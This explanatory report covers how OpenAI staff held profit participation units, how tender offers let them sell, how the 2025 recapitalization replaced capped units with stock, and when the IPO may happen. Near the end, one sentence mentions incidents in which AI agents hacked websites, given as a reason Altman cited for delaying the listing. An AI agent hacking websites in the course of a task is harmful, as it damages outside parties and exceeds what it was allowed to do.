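# The financial stakes of OpenAI employees and alumni in the company's for-profit conversion

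## What did OpenAI's employees own before the conversion?

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, and until 2025 that company paid its staff partly in profit participation units (PPUs), which were claims on future profits. PPU holders had no say in running the company, and a profit cap limited the total they could receive.

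On 28 October 2025, OpenAI replaced these capped claims with ordinary stock in a transaction it calls the recapitalization. "Conversion" here means the whole change, from the first plans in 2024 to that transaction. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, current and former employees and investors together held 47% of the company afterward, Microsoft roughly 27%, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, 26%. What the staff gained or lost depends on what they owned before, which outsiders have often described incorrectly.

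### Why a nonprofit wanted to pay in equity

OpenAI's founders discussed giving employees a stake before OpenAI created the company that eventually did so. Details of these early negotiations emerged in 2026, at the trial of co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn to profit. The founders, including Musk, had decided nearly a decade earlier that they needed a for-profit to attract top talent and raise large sums, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Local News Matters dates the "intense" discussions to the fall of 2017. One proposal was a corporation that would take in investment and give employees a share in its future success. Co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that Musk hold a bare majority and each of them 11%. The talks failed because Musk wanted control of the for-profit and the others refused.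 He left the board in 2018.

As a nonprofit, OpenAI had no shares to give its employees. Sam Altman, a co-founder and later the chief executive, testified that he gave the nonprofit $3.75 million at the start and then gave early employees "a multiple of that" in equity interests he held himself, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. This could hardly have worked as a pay policy for a laboratory that planned to grow.

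In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced what became the lasting arrangement for employees' stakes, a limited partnership called OpenAI LP. The nonprofit ran the business as general partner, while investors and employees were limited partners, who share in the returns without running the business. The new company had about 100 staff, and OpenAI expected to spend billions of dollars on computing and on "attracting and retaining talented people". It wanted to offer those people "startup-like equity" while keeping the nonprofit's mission first. As a compromise, it created a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and staff could earn a return up to a limit and everything above that belonged to the nonprofit.

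Employees' stakes resembled startup equity, but with limits from the start. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of principles, came before their returns, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of the nonprofit's board could hold stakes in the partnership at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, and OpenAI expressly said these included payouts to employees. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the legal scholar Gad Weiss treats OpenAI as a leading example of a design meant to put public interest before profit. He writes that the nonprofit's complete control and the caps on investor and employee returns set the company apart from common practice in Silicon Valley.

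### How a profit participation unit worked

The legal structure around the units changed over the years. According to *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (Crouse, 2025), by September 2025 the nonprofit owned OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the for-profit side. A holding company pooled the interests of the nonprofit, the employees and the investors, and was the majority owner of OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit business. Microsoft had a minority economic interest in that business.

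Employees held their interest in OpenAI Global indirectly. A standard exit letter from OpenAI (2024) refers to units in Aestas Management Company, LLC, which the departing employee had received under Unit Grant Agreements. Each unit corresponded to a unit in a second company, Aestas, LLC, which had earlier been named Aestas LP and OpenAI Holdings, LP. The name OpenAI Holdings suggests that this second company was, or grew out of, the holding company Crouse describes. Through their units, employees had a share in any profits that reached Aestas, LLC from OpenAI Global.

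The best evidence on the rights that came with a unit is the operating agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), dated 10 April 2023, of which only some pages are public. The first public page warns that the company exists to advance the nonprofit's mission, may never make a profit and has no obligation to do so. The company may also put any or all of OpenAI Global's cash flow back into research without owing the members anything, so a holder could receive nothing even if OpenAI made money. Crouse quotes a similar caution from the corresponding agreement for OpenAI Global, which said investors would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

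A grant began with an issue date. From then on the units vested, which means that the employee earned them by length of service. The Aestas, LLC agreement sets the standard schedule:

- nothing vests during the first year;
- 25% vests on the first anniversary of the issue date;
- the other 75% vests in equal monthly instalments over the following three years.

An employee who received 4,800 units would have none vested until twelve months, when 1,200 vested, followed by 100 more each month until the end of the fourth year. If she resigned after eighteen months, she would have 1,800 vested units and lose the other 3,000. Each later grant was a separate interest with its own four-year schedule, so a long-serving employee normally had several vesting at the same time. The company could agree on different terms with anyone. The one-year wait, called a cliff, is common among startups. OpenAI dropped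 it only after the conversion, as *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) reported in December 2025.

Members could not freely turn vested units into money. Under the agreement, a member who left had no right to a payment but kept the vested units, provided he or she signed a release of legal claims within 60 days. No member could transfer any part of an interest, including a right to its future income alone, without the company's prior consent, and a transfer that broke the rules was void. The company itself could not agree to some sales, such as one that would push the number of registered holders above 2,000 or cause the tax authorities to treat Aestas as a publicly traded partnership. That left the tender offer, an organised sale in which holders may sell a limited amount at a set price. The company decided when to hold one and on what terms.

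A unit did not bring any control either. The manager of Aestas, LLC was OpenAI GP, the nonprofit's subsidiary. Altman signed for OpenAI GP twice, once as manager and once as the members' attorney-in-fact, with power to sign on their behalf. A member who left became an "assignee", who kept the economic rights in the vested units but lost the others, including any vote on company matters and any right to see the books. Once a year an assignee could pay an accounting firm to check that all the distributions due had arrived, but the firm could report only on that question and could not pass on the accounts. The clause suggests that serving members could vote on some matters. The public pages do not list them, but they did not include running OpenAI.

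### The order of payment

OpenAI was far from having profits to share. Raines's *OpenAI isn't selling equity* cites an estimate by The Information that the company was on course to lose as much as $5 billion in 2024. The order in which future profits would be paid out still mattered, because it determined how much a buyer should pay for a unit.

Investor documents that Fortune described in January 2023 provide the fullest account of how profits would be distributed. Holders called "first close partners" would get their principal back first, though Fortune found it unclear who they were. Microsoft would then receive preferential treatment. According to Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, an investor-research page, Microsoft would take the majority of profits until it had recovered its $13 billion, then continue to share in them up to its own cap. Raines puts Microsoft's share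 of future distributions at 49%. Fortune reported caps of $92 billion for Microsoft and up to $150 billion for the venture investors who took part in a tender offer then under way. Any profits left after everyone had reached their cap would go to the nonprofit.

Sacra places the earliest employees first in the order of payment, beside the earliest investors. That is hard to reconcile with Fortune's documents, in which the first payment is a return of principal, because employees who had paid nothing for their units had no principal to get back. It seems more likely that staff shared in profits at a later stage, together with the investors other than Microsoft, but this is unconfirmed because the section of the Aestas agreement on distributions is not public.

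Investors in OpenAI's tender offers bought employees' own "profit units", as Victor and Woo reported of one offer in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*. OpenAI had begun that offer alongside talks with Microsoft. Under the Aestas, LLC agreement, the economic attributes of an interest pass to the buyer unless the company consents to something else. By default, then, a buyer took over whatever cap the seller's units carried, and had a reason to pay less for units close to their cap.

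### How high was the cap for staff?

The cap was a multiple of a holding's original value. For an investor, that value was the amount invested, so someone who put in $10 million under a cap of 100 times could receive at most $1 billion. Employees put in no money, so the multiple had to apply to a value that OpenAI assigned to their units at the time of the grant. If that value was $200,000, a cap of 10 times meant a lifetime maximum of $2 million, and a cap of 100 times meant $20 million. The public evidence does not settle which cap applied to employees, though the answer greatly affects what the conversion was worth to them.

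OpenAI's 2019 announcement capped returns at 100 times the investment for first-round investors, though many people have since repeated the figure as if it covered everyone. The cap reflected the risk those investors were taking, and OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds. For everyone else, including staff, the company wrote only that returns had a cap "negotiated in advance on a per-limited partner basis". *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a post that collects the evidence, cites a 2021 remark by Altman that the cap was in "single digits now", apparently for new investments. The post concludes that OpenAI negotiated a cap with each investor rather than setting one general cap, but acknowledges uncertainty about how employee equity worked.

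The pay-data site Levels.fyi, which gets its information largely from employees and job candidates, has reported a cap of 10 times for PPUs. This is the most direct published figure for staff. It is consistent with the other evidence, since one would expect a cap of around ten on grants made after the investors' multiple had fallen into single digits. However, the figure is second-hand and may only describe offers from a particular period.

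Two weaker sources give higher caps. Sacra gives 100 times for the earliest employees. VestedGrant's *The OpenAI PPU (Profit Participation Unit)*, a tax-planning blog, gives 10 or 100 times depending on the grant, but there are two good reasons to discount it. It describes a PPU as a contractual right that OpenAI Global issued, whereas the agreement and the exit letter show a membership unit in the Aestas companies. It also says the multiple applied to a face value of $1 for each unit granted in 2024. On those terms no unit could pay more than $100, yet in December 2024 the Japanese investor SoftBank was offering staff $210 per unit (Fortune, 2024). SoftBank had no reason to pay that much for a unit capped at $100.

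The cap probably differed by year of grant. OpenAI said at the outset that it would set caps separately for each limited partner and that it expected the investors' multiple to fall. The Aestas, LLC agreement divides units into successive "series", which would have made it simple to attach one multiple to the units of 2019 and another to those of 2022. A high cap for the first hundred employees and one near 10 times for the thousands who came later would reconcile most of the reports. But this is a reconstruction, and no public grant document confirms either cap.

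The Information and The Economist both reported in 2023 that the profit cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged the change when *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* appeared. The Economist described the increase as applying to investors, and it is unknown whether staff would have benefited. If the increase compounded, any cap it covered would have doubled in a little under four years, a large loosening of a limit that OpenAI had presented as a safeguard for the public.

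### Options, restricted stock and the PPU

Most technology companies give their staff equity in one of two other forms. A stock option is a right to buy shares at a price the company sets on the day of the grant. The holder profits if the shares rise above that price, but has to pay for them. A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is a promise to deliver shares once certain conditions are met, usually a period of service and, in a private company, often a sale of the company or a stock market listing.

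| | PPU | Stock option | RSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the holder has | A claim on future profits | A right to buy shares at a fixed price | A promise of shares |
| Cost to the holder | None | The fixed price | None |
| Limit on the gain | The profit cap | None | None |
| Vote | No control over the company | Usually, after buying the shares | Usually, after receiving the shares |
| Usual US tax | Capital gains tax on sale | Varies with the type of option | Income tax when the shares arrive |

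PPUs had advantages for employees. Staff did not have to buy them, and Aspiriant's *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a wealth adviser's guide for OpenAI staff, notes that holders typically pay capital gains tax when they sell, whereas RSUs may be taxed as ordinary income. The main weakness of PPUs was that their value depended on profit. Raines argues that shares in a loss-making startup can still pay off through a listing or a takeover, but a PPU in a company that never turns a profit has no intrinsic value, and its holder can only hope to sell it to someone more optimistic. He slightly overstates the contrast, because the Aestas agreement entitled even former employees to their part of any distributions if the company dissolved. But his main point holds, since until October 2025 any cash staff received for their units came from investors betting on profits that did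 not yet exist.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced when it switched to RSUs. The change most likely came around the recapitalization or soon after, because an RSU needs stock behind it and as late as May 2025 OpenAI was still describing "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock" as something it was moving towards. Aspiriant wrote in May 2026 that "newer equity grants" were RSUs, but gave no date for the change. According to Fortune's report on the SoftBank sale, sellers had to have received "restricted stock units" more than two years earlier, which would put the change in 2022 or before. Fortune was almost certainly using the term loosely for PPUs, since OpenAI's exit letters from 2024 refer to Aestas units.

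### Why holders told the tax authority that a grant was worth $0

When PPU holders looked at their units again in 2024, they were alarmed by the value reported for tax. According to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars*, former employees said that with each grant they had to send the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, a document giving its fair market value as $0. CNBC saw a copy of the document. But according to Levels.fyi, OpenAI told job candidates what it believed their units were worth, based on the latest price investors had paid for them.

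CNBC did not explain why, but the likely reason lies in ordinary US tax practice. PPUs closely resemble what tax lawyers call profits interests, which partnerships and limited liability companies commonly grant to staff. A profits interest gives its holder a share of the value the business creates after the grant, but none of the value it already had. Companies often ensure this by setting a threshold and giving the holder a share only of proceeds above it. If a company worth $20 billion granted such a unit and sold everything for $20 billion the same day, the earlier owners would take all the money and the new holder would get nothing. By that test the unit is worth $0 on the day of the grant, however much an investor might pay for its prospects.

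The form was very probably an 83(b) election, named after a section of the US tax code. It lets people who receive unvested property pay tax on its value when it is granted, instead of on its value at each later vesting date. With the units valued at $0, the holder owes no tax at the grant or at vesting. When the holder sells, the gain can count as a capital gain, which the US generally taxes more lightly than wages. The tax saving could be very large for someone whose units rose a hundredfold over four years of vesting.

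Some of this is conjecture. If newer units carried higher thresholds, they should have been worth less than older ones, yet Levels.fyi reported that all PPUs had the same value. Companies can close such a gap by letting newer holders catch up out of later profits, and OpenAI may have done so. The $0 also cannot have been the "original value" to which the profit cap applied, because a cap of ten times $0 would have allowed no profit. OpenAI must have used some other figure, which it has not published.

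The Aestas, LLC agreement allowed the company to buy out a former employee at fair market value at any time. Holders who had sworn to the IRS that this value was $0 asked whether they could lose all their units for that price. The filing covered only the value on the day of the grant, so it would have been weak evidence that the units were still worth nothing years later, when investors were paying millions for them. OpenAI told CNBC that it had never required a repurchase at $0.

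## How have employees and alumni turned their holdings into cash?

Current and former OpenAI staff have sold their holdings mostly through seven sales that the company arranged or approved between 2021 and 2026. The four sales since late 2024 brought them about $16 billion. OpenAI decided who could take part and how much each person could sell, and until mid-2024 its rules favoured current employees.

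### How a tender offer works

A tender offer usually begins when OpenAI finds investors who want to buy existing holdings. OpenAI and the investors agree on a price and a maximum total, and OpenAI then sends the offer to everyone it considers eligible. Each holder decides by a deadline how much to sell, up to a personal limit. If holders want to sell more than the investors have agreed to buy, the offer is oversubscribed and OpenAI has to reduce the amount some of them can sell. The investors then pay the sellers.

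OpenAI receives none of the money when staff sell their holdings, whereas in a funding round it issues new shares and keeps the proceeds. Investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in a funding round in October 2024, and staff sold the same amount of their own holdings in October 2025, so the two transactions are easy to confuse.

Section 7.9 of the Aestas, LLC agreement let OpenAI GP, as manager, choose the timing, price and size of any sale, as well as the sellers and buyers, so holders could not count on a sale in any given year. A person with knowledge of the matter told CNBC in June 2024 that OpenAI had told employees it would try to hold a sale roughly every year, but that this depended on how the company and the market were doing.

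Holders had few other ways to sell. In mid-2024 OpenAI had no prospect of a stock market listing and had become too expensive for almost any company to buy. Although sales need OpenAI's consent, some staff have sold in separate deals, according to *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), an account by the Chinese financial site 金融界 of reporting by Bloomberg and The Information. According to the same account, OpenAI has recently cracked down on unauthorised sales, including those through special purpose vehicles, which are shell companies that acquire a holding and then sell stakes in themselves to outside investors.

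The sales also served OpenAI's purposes. *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk’s SpaceX* (Ghaffary, 2025) describes them as a common way for large startups to reward and keep staff and to attract investors. OpenAI badly needed to keep people in 2025, when Meta was offering some researchers packages worth more than $100 million. Several OpenAI employees had already left for Meta that year, including Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025). A sale can also make employees more likely to leave, since someone who has just received several million dollars has less need of the job. Limits on how much each person can sell reduce that risk by leaving them with shares to sell next time.

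### Seven sales in five years

| Date | Valuation | Buyer | Total sold | Sellers | Limit per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | – | – | – | – | Probably $10 million for staff, $2 million for leavers |
| April to June 2023 | – | Venture investors | – | – | Probably $10 million for staff, $2 million for leavers |
| November 2023 to March 2024 | $86 billion | Group led by Thrive Capital | – | – | Probably $10 million for staff, $2 million for leavers |
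| December 2024 | $157 billion | SoftBank | About $1.5 billion | About 400 eligible | $10 million |
| By August 2025 | $300 billion | SoftBank | $1 billion | – | – |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Dragoneer, MGX, T. Rowe Price and others | $6.6 billion | More than 600 | $30 million |
| August 2026 | $852 billion | OpenAI | About $7 billion | – | – |

The dates of the first three sales come from an internal OpenAI document that CNBC obtained. The limits for those sales are only probable because CNBC reported that they applied in "at least two" offers, without specifying which. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reports that the third sale was complete by mid-February 2024, about a month before the end date in OpenAI's document. The dates probably differ because former staff sold later than current staff, as they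 usually did. OpenAI had planned that sale for 2023, and it was still pending when the board dismissed Altman that November.

Most sales were priced at the valuation of the latest funding round. SoftBank paid $210 a unit in December 2024, which matched the $157 billion valuation of the round two months earlier, and the August 2026 price matched a round that closed in March. The October 2025 sale was an exception, because OpenAI began arranging for staff to sell at a $500 billion valuation while investors were still paying into a round at $300 billion.

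Some sellers missed the higher price because of when they sold. SoftBank had started negotiating its separate $1 billion purchase before talks on that price began, and it closed the deal at a $300 billion valuation. If the unit price moved in line with the valuation, someone who sold SoftBank $3 million of units could have sold them for about $5 million in October.

None of the four sales since late 2024 involved more than about 1.3% of the company by value. The most each person could sell rose from $10 million to $30 million between December 2024 and October 2025, but the valuation slightly more than tripled, so a person at the limit could sell about the same fraction of OpenAI each time. If an early employee had $100 million of vested units in December 2024 and sold $10 million, her remaining $90 million would have grown to about $287 million by October 2025, ignoring new shares issued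 in between. She could then sell another $30 million. The people with the largest holdings thus became rich in cash, and their remaining stakes were still worth more than what they held before they started selling.

### The two-year rule

OpenAI excluded recent arrivals from the sales, but published accounts differ on whether the two-year minimum applied to a seller's stock grants or time at the company. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees*, reported that sellers in the December 2024 SoftBank sale needed grants more than two years old. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, also describes a two-year wait before employees may sell their stock. But Clark reported that the $500 billion sale was open to current and former employees who had spent at least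 two years at the company.

An engineer who joined in 2020 and received a second grant in early 2024 would have vested more than a third of that grant by October 2025. She could sell the vested part if the rule concerned her years of employment, but none of it if the rule concerned the age of the grant. Someone who resigned in 2021 after eighteen months could sell only under the grant-age rule. That rule seems more likely, since two of the three accounts describe one like it, though OpenAI may have changed the rule between sales.

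On either reading, the rule excluded most of the workforce. OpenAI had more than 2,000 employees in December 2024, but only about 400 current and former staff qualified for SoftBank's offer. Sellers needed a grant from before December 2022, so almost everyone hired after ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022 had to wait. By October 2025 the cut-off had moved to October 2023, which fits the observation in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that many sellers were getting their first chance since ChatGPT came out.

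### Lower limits for people who had left

Until June 2024, OpenAI sorted sellers into three groups. Current staff sold first and, in at least two offers, could sell up to $10 million each. Former staff typically sold months later and could sell only up to $2 million each. At constant prices, a former employee selling the maximum once a year would have needed ten years to sell $20 million of vested units, while a current employee would have needed two.

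Former staff who had joined a competitor could not take part in the official offer. OpenAI instead arranged for each of them to sell directly to OpenAI or to an investor it had approved in advance.

OpenAI explained these distinctions in the internal document that CNBC saw. It handled former staff separately to avoid delaying the sale for current staff, and to learn how much current staff wanted to sell before committing to terms for everyone else, which in effect left former staff with whatever capacity remained. The company gave a legal reason for treating people at competitors differently. Everyone in the same tender offer has to receive certain information, and OpenAI's past offers had included detailed financial data and details of unannounced deals with Microsoft that were still under negotiation. Keeping such material from a rival's employees is a good reason to give them a separate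 channel, but not to set a lower limit for a former employee who had retired or gone to a university.

A spokesperson told CNBC that all eligible current and former employees had been offered the same price, wherever they worked and whatever they had signed on leaving. The price may well have been the same, but the amounts and dates differed. OpenAI also had wide discretion over who counted as eligible. Its exit papers required sellers to comply with all applicable company policies "as determined by OpenAI", and stated that departing employees who refused to sign would be excluded from future sales.

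Lawyers disagreed about how unusual this was. Doug Brayley, a partner at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" but that many private companies keep wide discretion over how staff resell equity. Others thought the treatment of people at competitors could cause legal trouble, especially in California, where the law disfavors agreements that stop people from working for a rival. One anonymous lawyer saw a "plausible argument" for future litigation on that ground.

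### Equal limits from June 2024

OpenAI changed course within weeks, in June 2024, when it sent holders a new document through the software it used to manage their equity. The document promised that "all sellers (current and former service providers) will have the same sales limit". According to Newsio's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies*, a copy of CNBC's report, former employees at competitors would now join the official offers on the same terms as other former staff. OpenAI also promised not to enforce any clause that let it force former employees to sell at fair market value, and to rewrite its documents to match.

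OpenAI kept one preference for current staff. If an offer was oversubscribed, it would fill their sale requests first and cut back only those from former employees.

The SoftBank sale six months later was the first under the new policy, and the exception already mattered. Holders had about $2 billion of eligible stock, Goldman reported, but SoftBank had agreed to buy at most $1.6 billion. Although the limit was nominally $10 million for everyone, OpenAI guaranteed that current employees could sell the full amount and former employees only $2 million, the same as the old limit.

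If everyone had sold all they could, former staff would have had to absorb the whole $400 million shortfall. OpenAI has not published their share of the $2 billion total, but if it was $800 million, for example, they could have sold only half of what they wanted. In practice not everyone sells, and the completed sale came to about $1.5 billion, slightly less than SoftBank's maximum, so the cutback may not have been necessary.

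Goldman pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who left OpenAI and founded its competitor Anthropic in 2021, would seemingly have qualified for the offer under the new policy. Under the earlier rules, OpenAI would have sent them to the separate channel for people at competitors. Anthropic declined to comment on whether any of its employees took part.

### Who got what in October 2025

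The sale that closed at the beginning of October 2025 was more than four times the size of SoftBank's. Staff sold about $6.6 billion of units to Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Dragoneer Investment Group, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, T. Rowe Price and others. The sale valued OpenAI at $500 billion, making it the world's most valuable startup. RTÉ's *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale* (2025), a Reuters report, gives the same total and buyers as Bloomberg. OpenAI's investors could not sell in this round, so all the money went to current and former staff.

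Some accounts have described this as about $11 million each. That is simply $6.6 billion divided by 600 people, and it hides a wide spread. According to the Wall Street Journal's figures, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives them, roughly 75 people sold the maximum of $30 million:

- 75 people at $30 million each received about $2.25 billion;
- the other sellers shared the remaining $4.35 billion;
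- if there were 525 of them, they received about $8.3 million each.

An eighth of the sellers received about a third of the money. The $8.3 million average is somewhat too high because there were more than 600 sellers, and many people probably sold much less. All these amounts are before tax.

OpenAI raised the amount staff could sell from an initial $6 billion to $10.3 billion, but holders sold only about two-thirds of that, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI completes $6.6B share sale at $500B valuation* (2025), which cites CNBC. Bloomberg's source for the sale suggested that the shortfall could show confidence in the company's long-term prospects. People close to a deal have an interest in presenting it that way, but the explanation is reasonable, since anyone who expected the price to keep rising had a reason to sell less than the maximum.

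The profit cap may also have given holders a reason to wait. In early October their units still carried the cap, and OpenAI was still negotiating its conversion with Microsoft. Staff who expected the company to remove the cap might have preferred to sell uncapped stock later. It is unclear how much this mattered, because investors buying at a $500 billion valuation had probably allowed for the conversion in their price. At Anthropic, where no profit cap was involved, a staff sale in early 2026 also fell short of the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors reportedly wanted to buy, and 金融界 suggests that some employees preferred to wait for the stock market listing.

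### OpenAI as the buyer

In August 2026 OpenAI completed the largest sale so far, this time buying the shares itself for about $7 billion. CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*, citing Bloomberg, reports a valuation of $852 billion, roughly the same as in the latest funding round. Preparations began after that round closed in March with $122 billion in commitments, so the company had money available.

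When an outside investor such as SoftBank or Thrive buys employees' shares, the investor pays them and OpenAI's own finances do not change. In August, OpenAI paid the $7 billion itself. According to The Information, the company burned $3.7 billion in cash in the first quarter of 2026, so the purchase cost as much as it would burn in nearly six months at that rate. All the remaining owners, including the OpenAI Foundation, bore part of that cost. If OpenAI cancelled the shares it bought, each of them now owns a slightly larger percentage of the company.

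Later evidence mostly suggests that OpenAI paid staff too little for their shares in August, rather than overpaying them at the remaining owners' expense. By December, it was asking new investors to accept a valuation of $1.25 trillion. At that valuation, staff would have received about two-thirds of what their shares were worth a few months later. But OpenAI had not yet raised all the money it wanted on those terms, so the valuation is less reliable than one based on a completed sale.

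OpenAI's reasons for doing without outside buyers are not public. 金融界 reports that several of the company's large investors had privately expressed concern that it was spending cash too fast for its growth, which might suggest that willing buyers were harder to find. The deal may also have been a way to prepare for a listing by letting staff take some money out first and relieving the pressure to sell. The same account treats this as the main purpose.

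### Donation rounds

Some staff have donated units to charity instead of selling them. OpenAI has at times opened "donation rounds", in which current employees could donate a certain amount of vested equity. It told staff that future rounds would probably be for "active employees only" and were "not guaranteed to happen", according to messages that CNBC saw. When the company gave former staff the same sales limits as current employees in June 2024, it did not mention donations.

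In the US, donating units directly has tax advantages over selling them and donating the proceeds. A person who gives a charity an asset she has held for more than a year can usually deduct its market value from her taxable income, and nobody pays capital gains tax on the growth. If she has $1 million of units that cost her nothing, and would owe tax at a combined rate of 30% on selling them, she can give the charity $1 million by donating the units but only $700,000 by selling them first. A former employee who could not join a donation round had to wait for a tender offer, sell the units, and donate what was left after tax.

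Several sellers in the October 2025 sale also put remaining shares into donor-advised funds, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports. Such a fund is an account at a charity. The donor takes the tax deduction in the year of the gift but can wait years before recommending which causes should receive the money. US law limits the yearly deduction to a percentage of the donor's income, so donors can deduct more in a year when they sell millions of dollars of stock. OpenAI must have approved these gifts, as it had to approve any transfer. It is not known whether it also let former employees make them.

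### Waiting for a stock market listing

After an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange, staff would no longer depend on tender offers. They could sell at the market price on any trading day once any restrictions on insiders had expired. On 8 June 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. This first formal step towards an IPO lets the regulator review a company's accounts before investors see them. OpenAI said it had not decided when to list.

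The expected IPO date soon moved back. Later in June the New York Times reported that the company was leaning towards 2027 instead of 2026. In August Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told employees at an all-hands meeting that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner (PYMNTS, *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027*, 2026). In September Altman ruled out 2026. In early November Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, said at a Wall Street Journal conference that he expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026).

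After a series of incidents in which AI agents hacked websites, Altman told Fortune that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" and that he was happy to wait while the company did what safety required (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He also presented the delay as the kind of decision that OpenAI's unusual structure was meant to allow, one not obviously in the interest of its shareholders, who include its staff.

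Safety is unlikely to have been the original reason, however. OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027 in June, mainly because of the listing of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, whose shares had jumped and then quickly fallen. Advisers had given Altman a choice between waiting until 2027 and listing in 2026 at a lower valuation, according to 金融界, and he refused to consider anything below $1 trillion. The safety incidents may have strengthened a decision OpenAI had largely made on financial grounds.

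The latest reports, from 1 December 2026, put the listing in the first half of 2027. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026), which relies on the Financial Times, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) both call this a postponement. The listing is later than originally hoped, but Altman had already given up on 2026 in September, so the reports only narrow the date. The private funding round was more worrying for staff. In September, OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. After weak demand, it lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and had received about $11 billion of that by early November.

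Staff could not sell at once even if OpenAI listed on schedule. Companies going public normally bar insiders from selling during a lock-up period, which commonly lasts about six months. OpenAI has not published its lock-up terms. If its lock-up lasted about six months and it listed in the first half of 2027, employees and alumni could not sell freely until some time between July and the end of that year.

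## How much was the removal of the profit cap worth to staff?

An employee who received $2 million of units in early 2023 would have held about $35 million of stock by August 2026, if new share issues had diluted her stake by 40%. A cap of 10 times would have limited her to $20 million, so removing it was worth at least $15 million to her. A cap of 100 times would not yet have reduced what she could receive. OpenAI has not published its employees' caps, so outsiders cannot tell which case applies. For people who joined from 2024 onwards, holdings were still worth far less than either cap would have allowed.

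### From capped returns to ordinary stock

The press reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, so OpenAI seems to have planned to loosen the cap before it decided to drop it. Under the company's first conversion plan, published in December 2024, a public benefit corporation would run the business and the nonprofit would become a separate charity. The plan did not mention the caps, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of campaigners that includes former OpenAI employee Page Hedley. In January 2025 the nonprofit's proposed stake was reportedly about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation.

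On 5 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. In an accompanying letter to employees, Altman wrote that the company was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". He said capped profits had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many AGI companies. He also wrote that the company needed hundreds of billions of dollars to make its services widely available, and might eventually need trillions. Fortune (2025) reported that the plan included removing the cap, and quoted Altman saying that more capital would also make acquisitions easier.

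Altman's explanation implied that the change would cost the nonprofit little. If competition stopped any one company from earning enormous profits, holders would rarely reach their caps. But investors had reportedly objected to the caps, which suggests they thought OpenAI might well earn enough to reach them. An opinion column in Advisor Perspectives (2025) said that investors might be cheering the announcement most.

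The nonprofit's proposed stake grew during the negotiations. In September the chair of OpenAI's board, Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, put it at more than $100 billion. The recapitalization of 28 October then divided the company as follows:

| Holder | Share of the stock | Value at $500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | About 27% | About $135 billion |
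| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | About $235 billion |

OpenAI has not said how much of the 47% belongs to staff or how many shares it gave for each unit. A unit close to its cap had little room left to grow, so it was worth less than one far below its cap. An exchange based on each unit's value would have given fewer shares for units near their caps. If OpenAI instead gave everyone the same number of shares per unit, the people nearest their caps gained the most.

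The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more stock in future. OpenAI describes the terms only in outline. For the Foundation to receive any of this stock, the share price has to rise more than tenfold, and the amount depends on how far the price exceeds that level when the warrant expires after 15 years. A tenfold rise over 15 years is about 16.6% a year. It would raise OpenAI's value from $500 billion to $5 trillion if the company issued no new shares, and to about $8.3 trillion if new shares diluted existing holders by 40%.

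### When a cap costs the holder money

A cap takes nothing from a holder whose units never reach it, but it makes the units less valuable in advance if there is some chance that they will. Suppose a unit has a 10% chance of growing 50-fold and a 90% chance of doubling. Its expected value is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and comes to the following multiples of the value at the grant:

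- without a cap, 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 2 = 6.8 times;
- with a cap of 10 times, 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 times;
- with a cap of 100 times, 6.8 times, because neither outcome reaches it.

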